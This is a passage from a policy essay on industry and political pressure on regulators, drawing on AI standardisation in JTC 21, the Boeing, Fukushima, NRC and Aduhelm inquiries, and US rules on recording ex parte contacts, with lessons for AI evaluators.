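The Commission had wanted the standards in 2025, but JTC 21 was still working on them in 2026, when the EU postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems. Late standards made the original timetable harder to keep. Developers would have had to meet legal requirements such as "acceptable" risk without a cited standard defining what counted. Large companies can pay lawyers to make an informed guess, but small ones often can't. In its February reply to the Ombudsman, the Commission said that the delay concerned it, that it was considering other ways to help developers comply, and that any substitute would have to be ready by the time the duties applied.

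The reason the standards were late is less clear. The dispute over ISO/IEC 42001 held up work on quality management by more than a year. Some of Corporate Europe Observatory's interviewees suspected that large companies had caused such delays on purpose because they preferred to keep the work at international level, where they face fewer critics, but the interviewees offered no direct evidence of intent. Members who refused to adopt an unsuitable standard also prolonged the dispute as much as those who proposed it, though they seem to have been right to refuse.

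There are also more ordinary explanations. JTC 21 had to reach consensus on how to protect fundamental rights, which harmonised standards had not covered before, and the Commission's review found many faults in the drafts. *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter 11* (2025), from the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC), reports that the board overseeing CEN and CENELEC's standards programme took two decisions that autumn to help JTC 21.

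The postponement benefited developers of high-risk systems, but this doesn't show that they caused it. Developers that took no part in JTC 21 gained as much time as those with employees on it. Evidence of deliberate obstruction would have to come from inside the process, such as minutes showing that one company's employees kept reopening settled questions, or emails in which their managers told them to.

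### Interviews and news reports

Researchers have also studied influence on AI rules outside the standards bodies. In an early study from 2024, researchers interviewed 17 AI policy experts about industry influence on American policy. Fifteen described agenda-setting, in which companies steer attention towards some issues and away from others. Thirteen mentioned direct advocacy to officials, ten influence over academic research, and nine control of information. The experts feared that industry influence would lead to no regulation, weak regulation, or rules that overemphasised some goals at the expense of others.

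The team proposed transparency requirements as one remedy for advocacy but suggested no remedy for procedural obstruction, in which companies use procedure to slow officials down. That fits the difficulty of explaining JTC 21's delays, since someone who wants to waste time can openly raise objections and call them diligence.

These interviews are now mainly of historical interest because they took place before the disputes over CAISI and embedded evaluators. The numbers show how many experts mentioned each channel, and experts will mention easily observed channels more often. Anyone who follows the news can see a company promoting its preferred topics, but only two people might know about a private threat to an official.

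In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) listed 27 "mechanisms of capture" in five categories and marked each one they found reported in 100 news articles. They chose 25 of the articles at random from a collection that the team's experts had gathered while discussing the subject. The other 75 were Reuters stories from 2023 to 2025, published around three international AI summits and the final negotiations on the EU's AI Act. They found 249 instances and judged that only 11 articles contained none.

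The two sets of articles gave very different results. The researchers marked lobbying in 40% of the articles from the experts' collection but in only 3% of the Reuters stories. For the "revolving door", in which people move between government and industry, the figures were 24% and 5%. The Reuters sample is the better guide to ordinary coverage, but it includes only stories about AI regulation, so it doesn't show how common these mechanisms are in AI news generally.

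The researchers also often disagreed about what counted as a mechanism. Two people read each of the 100 articles independently. They marked exactly the same mechanisms in only 21 articles, agreed on some but not all in 44, and had none in common in 35. They settled the differences by discussion and dropped instances where one of them still thought the evidence was too weak. This is a reasonable way to produce an agreed list, but another pair might well have agreed on a different one.

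The list also covers much more than external pressure. Besides private meetings, bribery, retaliation and economic threats against governments, it includes exaggerating what a technology can do, complaining in public that rules are unfair and disregarding copyright law. A chief executive who tells a newspaper that regulation stifles innovation, the most common justification the researchers found, is arguing openly, even if the argument is weak. Breaking a law is a matter for the courts and need not involve trying to influence the people who enforce it.

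Birhane and colleagues acknowledge that their data cannot show whether any of these mechanisms changed a rule, yet they call on policymakers to treat capture as an emergency. Their data support a weaker conclusion, that journalists often report behaviour that could influence regulation. The catalogue could still help people drafting a disclosure rule check which methods the rule would miss.

### Evidence in public comments

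American agencies usually have to publish a proposed rule, invite comments and consider them before issuing the final version. In theory, a company could overwhelm an agency with technical material at this stage, as Wagner warned. In *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) tested part of this idea by counting the sources cited in comments on AI policy.

The researchers collected 13,698 comments on 40 proposed rules and requests for information from ten federal agencies. After they removed very short comments, near-duplicates from mass campaigns and files without usable text, 2,664 remained. They used a language model to extract the citations and checked its output against documents they had marked by hand. The model found 81% to 90% of the citations, depending on their form, and about 80% of what it extracted was correct.

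Businesses cited fewer sources than the researchers had reason to expect. In comments of equal length, universities cited 2.4 times as many sources as businesses, civil society groups 2.3 times as many and trade associations 1.7 times as many. Only individuals cited fewer sources than businesses. Universities cited research articles at about eight times the rate of businesses, which mainly cited websites.

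Trade associations cited legal sources more than three times as often as individual businesses did. Tran and colleagues suggest that companies tell the agency about their own experience and leave the legal case to their associations. If so, a researcher who read only companies' comments would underestimate how well industry argues.

Organisations often cited their own work. Of the commenters the researchers examined, 38 (5%) made 55% of these self-citations. These were 13 civil society groups, ten businesses, nine universities and six trade associations. When businesses cited their own research, 64% of it had not yet passed peer review, compared with 38% for universities. The researchers treat this difference as a lead for further study.

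Tran and colleagues found little sign that businesses use public comments alone to overwhelm regulators with information, but their method may have missed some cases. They measured citations at a given comment length, whereas Wagner was worried about the total volume and complexity of what an agency receives. They also left out reports and other material attached to comments, where a company would probably put ten thousand pages of logs. A comment with few citations can still persuade an official who trusts the company's engineers.

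The study does not measure influence, because many of the proposals never became binding rules. It also covers only public comments, and a business that can get a meeting with the head of an agency may not bother to write a well-sourced comment.

### Showing that a text changed because of pressure

Seats, meetings and comments show that a company had an opportunity to influence a rule, but not whether it succeeded. In the ISO/IEC 42001 dispute, large companies had many seats, a sympathetic editor and a finished text, but they still did not get JTC 21 to adopt the text unchanged.

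Tran and colleagues summarise research that compares comments with the rules that followed, most of which concerns subjects other than AI. Early studies found little sign that business had more influence than other groups. Later studies with more data found that well-resourced commenters, especially businesses, had a disproportionate effect on final rules. But studies that analysed very large numbers of comments by computer found weak links at best between what commenters asked for and what agencies did.

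Alexander Love examined 854 federal rules from 2017 to 2023 and found that in about two-thirds of the cases where an agency cited a comment, it made no accompanying change to the binding text. Love argues that agencies discuss comments partly to protect themselves in court. Even frequent mentions of a company are therefore an uncertain measure of its influence, because the agency may be explaining why it rejected the company's requests.

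To find out whether companies changed an AI standard, a researcher would need much more than a membership list:

- every draft, with its date;
- the name, employer and clients of whoever proposed each change, and the reasons they gave;
- a record of private contacts with the people who decided;
- the fate of similar clauses that no company opposed.

The last item provides a comparison. Suppose a committee weakens 20 of the 40 draft clauses that companies objected to (50%) and 18 of the 60 that nobody objected to (30%). The objections may have caused the difference, or the companies may have objected to badly written clauses that would have been weakened anyway. The researcher could ask engineers who don't know about the objections to rate the quality of all 100 clauses, then compare clauses with similar ratings. If the gap remained, company influence would be a much better explanation.

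That would largely meet Carpenter and Moss's requirement to show that policy actually shifted and that industry plausibly caused the shift. It would still not prove external pressure, because the companies might have won by argument in an open meeting. The record of private contacts is the only item on the list likely to reveal pressure, and JTC 21's members have no known duty to keep one.

Comparing drafts would also miss influence that came before the first draft. In late 2024, more than a third of the standards that JTC 21 was developing closely resembled international ones. Corporate Europe Observatory identified the editors of seven of those international standards, and six of the editors worked for companies. If a company wrote its preferred clause into the international text years earlier, JTC 21 could copy it without anyone asking, and a researcher comparing the European drafts would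 find no change.

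## Official inquiries into pressure on regulators in aviation, nuclear power and medicine

Researchers who study AI standards rarely see the private contacts behind a decision, but investigators of older industries sometimes have. After two air crashes, a nuclear disaster and a disputed drug approval, legislators in the United States and Japan collected internal emails, staff surveys and testimony about how outsiders influenced regulators. The United States has had no recent nuclear disaster, but members of its nuclear regulatory commission have testified to Congress about pressure from their own government.

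### Boeing and the Federal Aviation Administration

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has to certify an American-made aircraft before anyone can sell or fly it in the United States. The agency doesn't have enough staff to review every new Boeing design fully, so it relies on the company's employees for much of the work (Stars and Stripes, 2021). Under a programme that began in 2005, the FAA authorises a manufacturer to run a unit of its own engineers who check designs against federal rules. Boeing pays its engineers in this role, known at the time as authorised representatives, but they are supposed to act for the FAA. Aviation authorities in other countries delegate similarly because a manufacturer's engineers know the product best.

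Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing all 346 people on board. In both, a faulty sensor caused new flight software, MCAS, to push the nose down repeatedly until the pilots lost control. The main account of how the plane won approval is the House Transportation and Infrastructure Committee's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). Over 18 months, investigators collected about 600,000 pages of records and interviewed current Boeing and FAA employees. Democratic staff wrote the report, so its harsher judgements are those of one party, but many of its findings rest on Boeing's own documents.

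The committee described four instances in which representatives failed to act for the FAA. In 2013, Boeing employees planned to present MCAS as an addition to an existing system, because calling it new might bring "a greater certification and training impact". A representative agreed to the plan. Four representatives also knew that a Boeing test pilot had once needed more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated unexpectedly in a simulator, a delay he considered catastrophic. Federal guidelines assume that pilots respond within four seconds. The committee found no evidence that any of the four told the FAA.

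In 2016 another representative raised concerns inside Boeing about repeated MCAS activation and faulty sensor data. Colleagues discounted the concerns, and the representative did not take them to the FAA, which is the kind of silence that Laffont and Tirole modelled. The committee conceded that not all such silence broke FAA rules, because representatives often had no duty to pass on this information.

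A survey that Boeing ran in November 2016, while the FAA was still assessing the MAX, is better evidence of pressure than silence alone. More than 520 members of Boeing's delegated unit took part. Of the representatives who responded, 39% said they had perceived "undue pressure" and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. Some 80% of those who had perceived pressure had done so in more than one situation. Their comments mentioned heavy workloads, tight schedules and confusion between their two roles.

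The managers count as outsiders under the definition of external pressure because they have no part in the FAA's decision, even though they work for the same company as the representatives. They also had a commercial reason to hurry, since Airbus was selling a rival plane. The leaders of the MAX programme kept a countdown clock in their conference room.

Bloomberg noted that the survey covered employees working on a range of airliners, not only the MAX. The survey also measured what representatives felt, so it does not show how many of them approved something they would otherwise have rejected. Boeing's chief executive, Dennis Muilenburg, told the committee that 97% of those surveyed understood how to report undue pressure. This is a weak answer, because an engineer can know the procedure and still be afraid to use it. Boeing's chief engineer, John Hamilton, gave a better one, saying that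 the company trained managers in how to treat representatives and that the FAA had audited its follow-up and agreed with it.

According to the committee, FAA managers also overruled their own technical experts at Boeing's urging, over rudder cables on the 737 MAX and lightning protection on the 787. In a draft survey of FAA safety staff from February 2020, 43% of respondents thought the agency delegated too much to industry. Among staff in the aircraft certification service, 56% thought that outsiders had too much influence on the FAA and that this affected safety. One anonymous employee summarized the message from above as "Don't rock the boat with Boeing," Shepardson reported for Reuters.

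The FAA certified the first MAX in March 2017 without fully understanding MCAS. A year earlier, Boeing managers had approved a redesign that gave the software more power over the plane at low speed. Within hours of that approval, Boeing asked the FAA to let it remove references to MCAS from the pilots' manual. The officials who agreed did not know about the redesign. The committee could not tell whether Boeing had coordinated the approval and the request. It also cited the Transportation Department's inspector general, who found that the FAA first analysed MCAS in detail in January 2019, after the first crash. The FAA had not finished its report when the second crash happened.

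Boeing and the FAA both maintained that the certification had followed the rules, and the FAA's unfinished report concluded that Boeing had complied with them. The committee replied that if a plane could meet the rules and crash twice in five months, the rules were at fault. That argument is persuasive, but it weakens the case that pressure caused the crashes, because the FAA might have approved the design under the same rules without pressure.

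FAA investigators had already found that some Boeing employees who were supposed to represent the FAA were representing Boeing instead. In a settlement that took effect in January 2016, Boeing paid $12 million and agreed that the two people at the top of its delegated unit would not advocate for the company. The survey took place ten months later and reached Congress only because an individual handed it over. Bloomberg reported that Boeing had not included it in the documents it formally provided.

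Later surveys suggest slow progress at best. In 2019, 44% of Boeing's safety engineers reported undue pressure, according to AviationPros' *Boeing Reports Safety Oversight Improved, Though Some Engineers Remain Wary*. In a subsequent survey, 49% said interference by management had eased, 45% saw no change and 6% thought it was worse. In the FAA's own 2021 survey, 35% of the Boeing employees interviewed raised conflicts of interest or a lack of independence (Aviación al Día, 2021). The questions and respondents differed, so the figures do not form a trend.

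Congress ordered a further study in 2020, when it changed how the FAA certifies planes. The resulting expert review found a disconnect over safety within Boeing and continuing concern about retaliation, Fortune (2024) reported. Boeing replied that it had taken important steps towards a safety culture that "empowers and encourages" its employees.

### Japan's regulator before Fukushima

In March 2011 a tsunami cut off power to the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in Japan, and three reactors melted down. Japan's parliament appointed a commission to find out why. According to Nuclear Engineering International, its ten members included two scientists, two lawyers, a journalist and a local resident. The commission held 900 hours of hearings and surveyed plant workers and people who had lost their homes.

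The commission called the accident "manmade" and blamed collusion between the government, the regulators and the plant's owner, TEPCO, according to the extract in beSpacific's *Report*. Scientific American's *Fukushima Disaster Blame Belongs with Top Leaders at Utilities, Government and Regulators* reports that the commission believed the disaster could and should have been avoided.

The regulator, NISA, was part of the ministry responsible for promoting nuclear power. The commission described NISA's relationship with TEPCO and the power companies' lobby group as regulatory capture, in which "the oversight of the industry by regulators effectively ceases". The quotation comes from the World Socialist Web Site (2012), a partisan outlet, but the trade magazine also reported the finding of capture. According to the website's summary of the report, both NISA and TEPCO knew that a tsunami could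 disable the plant's back-up power and did nothing about it.

The parliamentary commission on the Fukushima accident traced the disaster to the way Japan had organised regulation rather than to the incompetence of particular people. The Investigation Commission on the Fukushima Nuclear Accident (2026), a separate inquiry that looked back after ten years, quotes the parliamentary report's criticism of TEPCO's "manipulative" management culture and its large influence on the regulators. TEPCO seems to have gained this influence through long and close contact with them.

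This makes Fukushima strong evidence of capture but weaker evidence of external pressure. Carpenter and Moss would ask which of NISA's decisions the industry had tried to change, and whether NISA would have decided differently without that pressure. NISA was part of a ministry that wanted more nuclear power, so it had its own reasons to avoid ordering expensive repairs. A rule requiring officials to record threats might have produced an almost empty register, even while the plant's owner got the decisions it wanted.

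### The White House and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which regulates American nuclear plants, has five members from both parties and was long among the most independent bodies in the federal government. In May 2025, NPR (2025) reported that the NRC now had to send new reactor safety rules to the White House for review and possible editing. President Trump also issued an executive order that month requiring the NRC to rewrite its regulations.

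Also in May, administration officials met the NRC's chair, David Wright, and senior staff. *DOGE told regulator to 'rubber stamp' nuclear* (Camacho and Behr, 2025) cites three people with knowledge of the meeting, who said that a representative of the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the administration's cost-cutting team, told the NRC to expect to "rubber stamp" reactors that the Energy or Defense departments had tested. Wright confirmed the remark at a Senate hearing in September and attributed it to Seth Cohen, a lawyer who had joined the government through DOGE (Camacho, Portuondo and Behr, 2025, *Takeaways from the big Senate NRC hearing*).

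None of the other inquiries uncovered such a direct request. The speaker and date are known, a witness confirmed the request to Congress, and it concerned the result of safety reviews that had not yet taken place. According to the Washington Examiner's *Regulators fear dismissal if they slow Trump nuclear power plans*, Wright testified that he quickly pushed back and said safety came first. He was describing his own conduct, but he had little reason to invent a disagreement with the administration that had made him chair.

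Cohen spoke more freely when the NRC was not in the room. ProPublica's *DOGE goes nuclear* quotes records of a meeting at a government laboratory that summer, where he told Energy Department officials to assume that the NRC would do "whatever we tell the NRC to do". After an exchange about radiation and babies, someone joked that this was why they didn't use AI transcription in meetings. The joke suggests that if officials had a duty to keep records, some might choose their words more carefully and others might stop taking notes.

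In June 2025 Trump fired Christopher Hanson, a Democratic NRC commissioner whose term ran until 2029. No president had fired an NRC commissioner before. ProPublica links the dismissal to Hanson's remarks about the agency's independence, while an E&E News article, reposted as The Jackpot's *How the NRC Lost Its Independence*, mentions his criticism of cuts to the federal workforce. Neither explanation proves the president's motive, but whatever it was, the dismissal could influence the remaining commissioners without anyone threatening them. *Dem NRC members warn they could be fired over safety decisions* (Portuondo and Camacho, 2025) reports that Democratic members told senators they might lose their jobs over their regulatory decisions.

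By February 2026 Trump had also replaced the chair (Camacho, *How the NRC lost its independence*, 2026). Three current officials told E&E News anonymously that the NRC made major decisions only with the consent of the White House or the Energy Department, and sometimes on their instructions. The new chair, Ho Nieh, told a House committee in April that the agency was not under attack (Portuondo, *Not under attack*, 2026). All five commissioners agreed at the same hearing that the NRC's independence was critical (American Nuclear Society, *NRC commissioners testify before U.S. House subcommittee*, 2026), but their agreement does little to show whether the NRC was still independent.

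Part of this was lawful direction, or at least open direction. The executive order was public, so anyone could argue against it, and the administration announced the dismissal. But the public learned of Cohen's remark at the May meeting two months later, from people who spoke without permission, and he was asking for approvals that the law left to the commission.

### Was the regulator too slow?

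The administration has a serious case for changing the NRC. It promised less red tape and quicker decisions, and Nieh argued that electricity demand made speed more important. *Independence does not mean isolation* (Acharya, 2026) reports Nieh's view that regulators had to license reactors faster, and FedScoop's *NRC efficiency plan to reuse DOE, DOD data met with skepticism* quotes him telling senators that the country urgently needed energy for AI data centres and industry. The complaint predates Trump. Breakthrough Journal's *Understanding the NRC Independence Debate* points out that advocates of nuclear power had been pressing for modern rules for years.

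The record on speed supports those who defend the changes at the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). Freedom Bunker's *The NRC Lost A Sixth Of Its Staff* (2026), which defends them, notes that the NRC once took nearly four years to license two reactors at the Vogtle plant in Georgia, even after hiring heavily. In September 2026, the NRC approved construction of a new type of small reactor after a 14-month review, compared with an earlier estimate of 36 months.

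The same article summarises a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. The NRC's staff fell from 2,957 in July 2024 to 2,477 in June 2026. Nine in ten of those who left had retired or resigned, and the NRC had dismissed only four people, though critics called the departures a purge. Most of the officials and outside parties the GAO consulted were not worried about the NRC's ability to ensure safety. The GAO said it was too soon to assess whether the new procedures made up for the lost staff.

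People can still resign because of pressure, and the GAO's count of dismissals doesn't show that. Commissioner Bradley Crowell told senators in May 2026 that the most experienced people were leaving, and that in 16 months the NRC had lost 510 employees and added only 59. The GAO's hiring figures look better partly because they cover a longer period and include a recovery that spring.

Some of the changes affect how closely the NRC watches existing plants, so slow licensing can't justify them. In *Trump has undermined the agency tasked with making sure America never has*, Nilsen (2026) reports that an internal document proposed cutting annual inspection hours by 40%. Officials said the inspectors who work permanently at each plant would be unaffected. Allison Macfarlane, who chaired the NRC under President Obama, compared the plan with the self-inspection that preceded Fukushima. Her warning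 deserves attention, but Japan's regulator sat inside the ministry that promoted nuclear power, whereas the NRC has commissioners from both parties who can object in public, as several have.

In critical opening remarks at a May 2026 hearing of the Senate Environment and Public Works Committee (2026), opponents also conceded that some of the turbulence had subsided and that the commission again had all its members.

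Faster approval could reflect either good management or poor scrutiny. A reactor approved in 2026 will not produce power for years, and a mistake in the review might not show until much later. It would help to know what the NRC's own specialists thought. In a September 2026 letter published by the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026), members of Congress asked Nieh who had developed and approved each of 27 new rules. They also requested every formal objection that staff had filed under the NRC's procedure for dissent. Such objections could show whether managers had overruled safety experts, even if there is no record of a call from the White House.

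### Biogen and the Food and Drug Administration

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides whether companies can sell a new medicine in the United States. In March 2019 Biogen stopped two late-stage trials of aducanumab, a drug for Alzheimer's disease, because an interim analysis suggested that they would fail. The FDA approved the drug two years later under the name Aduhelm. Staff of the House Oversight and Energy and Commerce Committees investigated for 18 months, reviewed more than 500,000 pages and published their findings in *The High Price of Aduhelm's Approval* (2022).

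The collaboration began at a neurology conference in May 2019. Biogen's head of research shared findings from the halted trials with Billy Dunn, who ran the FDA's neuroscience office, and Dunn suggested a formal meeting. The FDA and Biogen then set up a working group to study the data. Between July 2019 and July 2020 their staff had at least 115 meetings, calls and substantive email exchanges, including at least 40 working group meetings.

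Nobody knows the full number of contacts, because the FDA did not keep a clear record of informal ones. The committees identified 66 calls and email exchanges that the FDA had not written up, but their wording leaves it unclear whether the 115 contacts include these. The FDA failed to record 57% of the contacts the committees found if they are included, or 36% if they are additional. The records of some working group meetings also fell short of the FDA's own procedures.

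A regulator has to talk to a company to understand its data, so contacts of this kind are not in themselves external pressure. The committees' summary of their evidence describes no threat to the FDA. Biogen had a motive to apply pressure, since it estimated that the drug could bring in as much as $18 billion a year, but the FDA official seems to have been a willing partner from the start.

The FDA's closeness to Biogen affected what the agency's outside advisers saw. The FDA and Biogen wrote a joint briefing document for the advisers' meeting in November 2020. FDA staff asked Biogen to move a paragraph the agency had written into the company's own section. The document did not adequately represent the views of FDA statisticians who doubted the evidence. None of the advisers voted to recommend ordinary approval.

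In April 2021 a council of FDA experts also gave unfavourable feedback. The FDA then switched to accelerated approval, which allows a drug on the market if it changes a measure that is reasonably likely to predict a benefit. For Aduhelm, that measure was the amount of a protein plaque in the brain, which the drug reduced. The FDA had considered ordinary approval for nine months but spent only three weeks reviewing the drug for accelerated approval. It also recommended a label that covered everyone with Alzheimer's, although Biogen had tested the drug only in people at an early stage of the disease. Biogen had private doubts about the broad label but decided not to object.

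The FDA told Becker's Hospital Review that it often interacts with companies during approvals and that it had cooperated fully with the committees (*Federal investigation blames FDA, Biogen for Aduhelm scandal*). A spokesperson said the agency had begun to carry out some of the recommendations (Reuters, in Lincoln Daily News' *Congressional report*). Biogen defended its integrity and quoted an internal FDA review from May 2021 that found no evidence that the contacts before the company's application were inappropriate.

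That review was more critical than Biogen's quotation implied. It also concluded that the collaboration "exceeded the norm in some respects" and that the joint document was a mistake, given how much FDA offices disagreed. The FDA had started the review only after the campaign group Public Citizen complained in two letters. Fortune's *Alzheimer's drug approval by FDA 'rife with irregularities'* (2022) reports that three advisers resigned in protest at the approval, and that Medicare, the public insurer for older Americans, eventually refused to pay for the drug outside clinical trials. Public Citizen notes that an inspector general began an investigation in August 2021.

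The committees wanted the FDA to record all substantive interactions with drug companies. In this case, that would have been more useful than recording only threats, since a log of threats might have been empty. Journalists and the FDA's own statisticians could have seen from a full log how often the neuroscience office was talking to Biogen. However, the FDA already had a procedure for documenting meetings, and its staff did not always follow it.

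### What the cases have in common

| Regulator | Who had influence | Main means | What the regulator did | How it came to light |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FAA | Boeing managers | Power over employees who acted for the FAA; access to its managers | Certified the 737 MAX | Two crashes, company records and a whistleblower |
| NISA | TEPCO and the power companies' lobby | Long, close contact | Left known dangers uncorrected | A disaster and a parliamentary inquiry |
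| NRC | White House, DOGE and Energy Department officials | A dismissal, review of rules and a private demand | Objected to the demand; sped up licensing and rewrote its rules | Leaks, then testimony |
| FDA | Biogen | Joint work, much of it unrecorded | Approved the drug over internal doubts | Public criticism and a congressional inquiry |

Explicit threats are rare in these records. Boeing's representatives worried about their careers, but the committee's main findings are about information that they and the company withheld from the FAA. At the FDA, the agency's own staff helped arrange the contacts. The NRC is the exception, perhaps because politicians can give officials orders, while companies have to persuade them.

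The regulators often had the right expertise. FAA engineers objected to Boeing's designs, and FDA statisticians doubted Biogen's data, but managers or other offices prevailed. A record of outside contacts would show who had spoken to those managers but not that a specialist had disagreed with them, so an overseer would also need to record internal dissent.

Insiders and critics also helped expose the problems. An individual gave Congress the Boeing survey, people who knew about the NRC meeting talked to reporters, and Public Citizen's complaints prompted the FDA's review. The United States and Japan later adopted duties to report pressure or contacts, but the inquiries had to rely on powers and people who volunteered information, which a routine register would not have.

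### Why inquiries cannot show how common pressure is

Legislators investigate when something has gone badly wrong, so these cases are a poor sample of regulators' decisions. Suppose regulators make 1,000 decisions, face pressure in 100 of them and give way in 10, two of which end in disaster. An inquiry into the two disasters will find that regulators gave way to pressure both times, although they resisted it in 90 cases out of 100. The inquiry would find the same if they had faced pressure in 500 decisions and given way in 400.

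Engineers on any large project raise many concerns, most of which turn out not to matter. After a crash, investigators search for the warnings that fit it, and hindsight makes the people who dismissed those warnings look worse than they might have at the time. This doesn't excuse Boeing's failure to tell the FAA about the simulator test, but it is a reason to be careful about inferring bad motives from one ignored email.

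The 2016 Boeing survey avoids part of the selection problem, because the company questioned its representatives before either crash and about more than one aircraft. This makes it the best evidence here of how often people in that position feel pressure. But it covers only one manufacturer, which had recently settled with the FAA over similar problems, and outsiders would probably never have seen it without the crashes. The committee chose to investigate only Boeing's delegated unit, so its findings don't show whether Boeing was unusual among manufacturers.

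### How far the cases apply to AI

The closest parallel to embedded evaluators is Boeing's representatives, who also depended on the company they checked. METR's staff at Anthropic are in a stronger position than those representatives, because Anthropic does not employ them and can't veto their findings. In the 737 MAX case, Boeing's representatives often had no duty to tell the FAA what they knew, which raises the question of what an evaluator must report when a company's employees mention a problem in passing.

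Fukushima showed the danger of giving one body conflicting jobs. The US Commerce Department's centre both tests the AI industry and serves as its contact point. Its conflict is milder than NISA's because it doesn't license anything, but a director who wants good relations with companies may hesitate to publish an embarrassing result. The FDA's experience is relevant to evaluators who draft reports with help from the company they are assessing. Even without a threat, joint drafting can leave disagreements out of the final text.

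The comparison with AI overseers is weakest on the power to refuse approval. The FAA, the NRC and the FDA all have it, so Boeing had to satisfy the FAA before it could sell the MAX. Most AI overseers lack it, so a company has less reason to fight them over a decision and more reason to control what they see and say.

An AI overseer with weak powers is also easier to avoid. Boeing couldn't respond to a strict FAA engineer by taking the MAX to another American regulator, whereas an AI developer can drop a private evaluator. The older cases may therefore understate how much influence developers gain when evaluators depend on them for access to models.

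An inquiry into AI oversight would also have fewer agreed standards and less available evidence. The FAA had detailed rules for safe aircraft, and the FDA had procedures for recording meetings, so investigators could compare what officials did with what they should have done. AI testers still disagree about what makes a good test, and confidentiality agreements cover much of their work. Investigators might therefore struggle to establish what a finding should have been, and so whether a company had distorted it.

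These differences would shrink if governments gave AI overseers the power to hold back a model, because companies would then have as much reason to influence the decision as Boeing and Biogen did.

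## Laws that already require pressure on officials to be recorded

The inquiries into Boeing, Fukushima and Biogen uncovered private contacts years after they took place. Some laws require officials or companies to record such contacts soon after they happen. Lawmakers have used four designs: putting private contacts on a public record, making people report interference to a regulator, letting ministers overrule a body only if they do so publicly, and forbidding instructions altogether. Only some of these laws lead to publication, and few cover the bodies that test AI.

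### Private contacts in formal hearings

The strictest American rule concerns *ex parte contact*, which means communicating with a decision-maker about a pending matter without the other parties or the public knowing. Congress passed the rule in 1976 as section 557(d) of title 5 of the US Code. Under the text in the Office of the Federal Register's *Administrative Procedure Act*, an outsider with an interest in a case may not privately raise its merits with anyone likely to take part in the decision, and those officials may not privately raise them with the outsider.

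An official who makes or receives a forbidden contact must put it on the public record. The official must file the letter, or a memo giving the substance of a conversation, along with any reply. If a party to the case knowingly broke the rule, the agency can require that party to show why it shouldn't lose the case as a result. The provision sets no penalty for an official who keeps a contact off the record, or for an outsider, such as a politician, who isn't a party to the case.

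The ban takes effect no later than when the agency gives notice of a hearing, and earlier for anyone who knows the notice is coming. But it applies only to formal, trial-like proceedings. According to a federal appeals court opinion on FindLaw, a statute must require the agency to decide "on the record after opportunity for an agency hearing". No statute requires the Commerce Department's AI testing centre to hold such a hearing before it reports on a model, so section 557(d) doesn't cover a call about its findings.

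The rule also exempts requests for a status report, and people may be tempted to use such requests to apply pressure. *PATCO v. FLRA* (1982) shows how this can matter. After the air traffic controllers' union went on an illegal strike in 1981, the Federal Labor Relations Authority had to decide whether to end the union's right to represent controllers. While it was deciding, Transportation Secretary Drew Lewis telephoned two of its members. He avoided the merits but told them that no serious settlement talks were under way and that he wanted a quick decision. Albert Shanker, who led a teachers' union, had dinner with one member and argued against punishing the controllers' union so severely. The authority still stripped the controllers' union of its right to represent them.

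The appeals court ordered a special hearing to establish who had said what. It found that Shanker had made an improper contact, even though he wasn't a party to the case, because his interest in it went beyond that of the general public. But it let the authority's decision stand. The court asked whether private contacts had "irrevocably tainted" the process, which depended on several things:

- how serious the contacts were and whether they might have influenced the result;
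- whether the person who made them benefited from the decision;
- whether the other side knew enough to reply;
- whether a new proceeding would serve any purpose.

Shanker had argued for the side that lost, so the contact had not helped him. As for Lewis, the court warned that even a question about procedure can be a subtle attempt to influence a decision. An official who receives such a call has to judge whether it was only about timing.

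In 1993 another appeals court applied the ban to the White House in *Portland Audubon Society v. Endangered Species Committee*. The committee, a group of senior officials who can exempt federal projects from the Endangered Species Act, had allowed timber sales in Oregon forests where the northern spotted owl lived. Environmental groups, relying on news reports with anonymous sources, alleged that the White House had summoned at least three members and pressed them to vote for the exemption.

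The court held that the ban applied to the president and his staff because the committee had to decide after a formal hearing, which made them interested persons outside the agency. It rejected the government's argument that the president cannot be an outsider to his own executive branch. This ruling set a precedent. The court also ordered an inquiry into the contacts, but the agency that wanted the exemption later withdrew its request, and the case never established what the White House had said.

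### Contacts about new rules

Agencies make most rules by taking public comments, without a formal hearing. Courts came close to banning private contacts in this process too. *Ex Parte Communications in Informal Rulemaking Proceedings* (Nathanson, 1977) summarises *Home Box Office v. FCC*, in which an appeals court said that once an agency had proposed a rule, its officials should not discuss the merits with interested persons outside public meetings. The same court soon backed away from this position.

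Its leading later case is *Sierra Club v. Costle* (1981). The Environmental Protection Agency had limited sulphur dioxide from new coal-fired power plants. An environmental group complained that officials had met coal companies, senators and White House staff after the comment period closed. The agency had put notes of most of these meetings in the public file, but had left out one with President Carter. The court upheld the rule.

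Read together, the cases draw the line as follows:

- In a formal hearing, nobody with an interest may privately discuss the merits with the decision-makers. Under *Portland Audubon*, this includes the White House, and any such contact goes on the record.
- In ordinary rulemaking, officials may meet companies privately. Under the Clean Air Act, which governed *Costle*, they must put documents and conversations of central relevance to the rule in the public file.
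- The president and his staff may privately urge an agency to choose a particular policy, and the agency doesn't have to record it, provided that the rule rests on evidence in the public file and not on facts supplied in private.

Suppose an agency is choosing between two limits on how well an AI model may perform at hacking, and the evidence on file supports either one. A White House adviser calls and asks for the looser limit. Under *Costle*, the agency can adopt that limit without mentioning the call. If the adviser also sent a company's secret study and the agency relied on it, the agency would have to put the study in the file. The court conceded that "undisclosed Presidential prodding" might change a result in a way judges could not detect. It accepted that risk because it didn't believe Congress had meant to remove politics from rulemaking.

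The court gave senators similar freedom to press the agency hard on behalf of their states. It would object only if they made the agency act on factors that Congress had not made relevant.

An agency can demand more openness than the courts do. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates American broadcasting and telecoms, treats most of its rulemakings as "permit-but-disclose". A company may meet officials privately, but within two business days it must file a memo that lists everyone present and summarises the data and arguments. The FCC extended the rule in 2011 to meetings where the company only repeats what it has already filed. A company that breaks the rule risks a fine or the loss of its claim.

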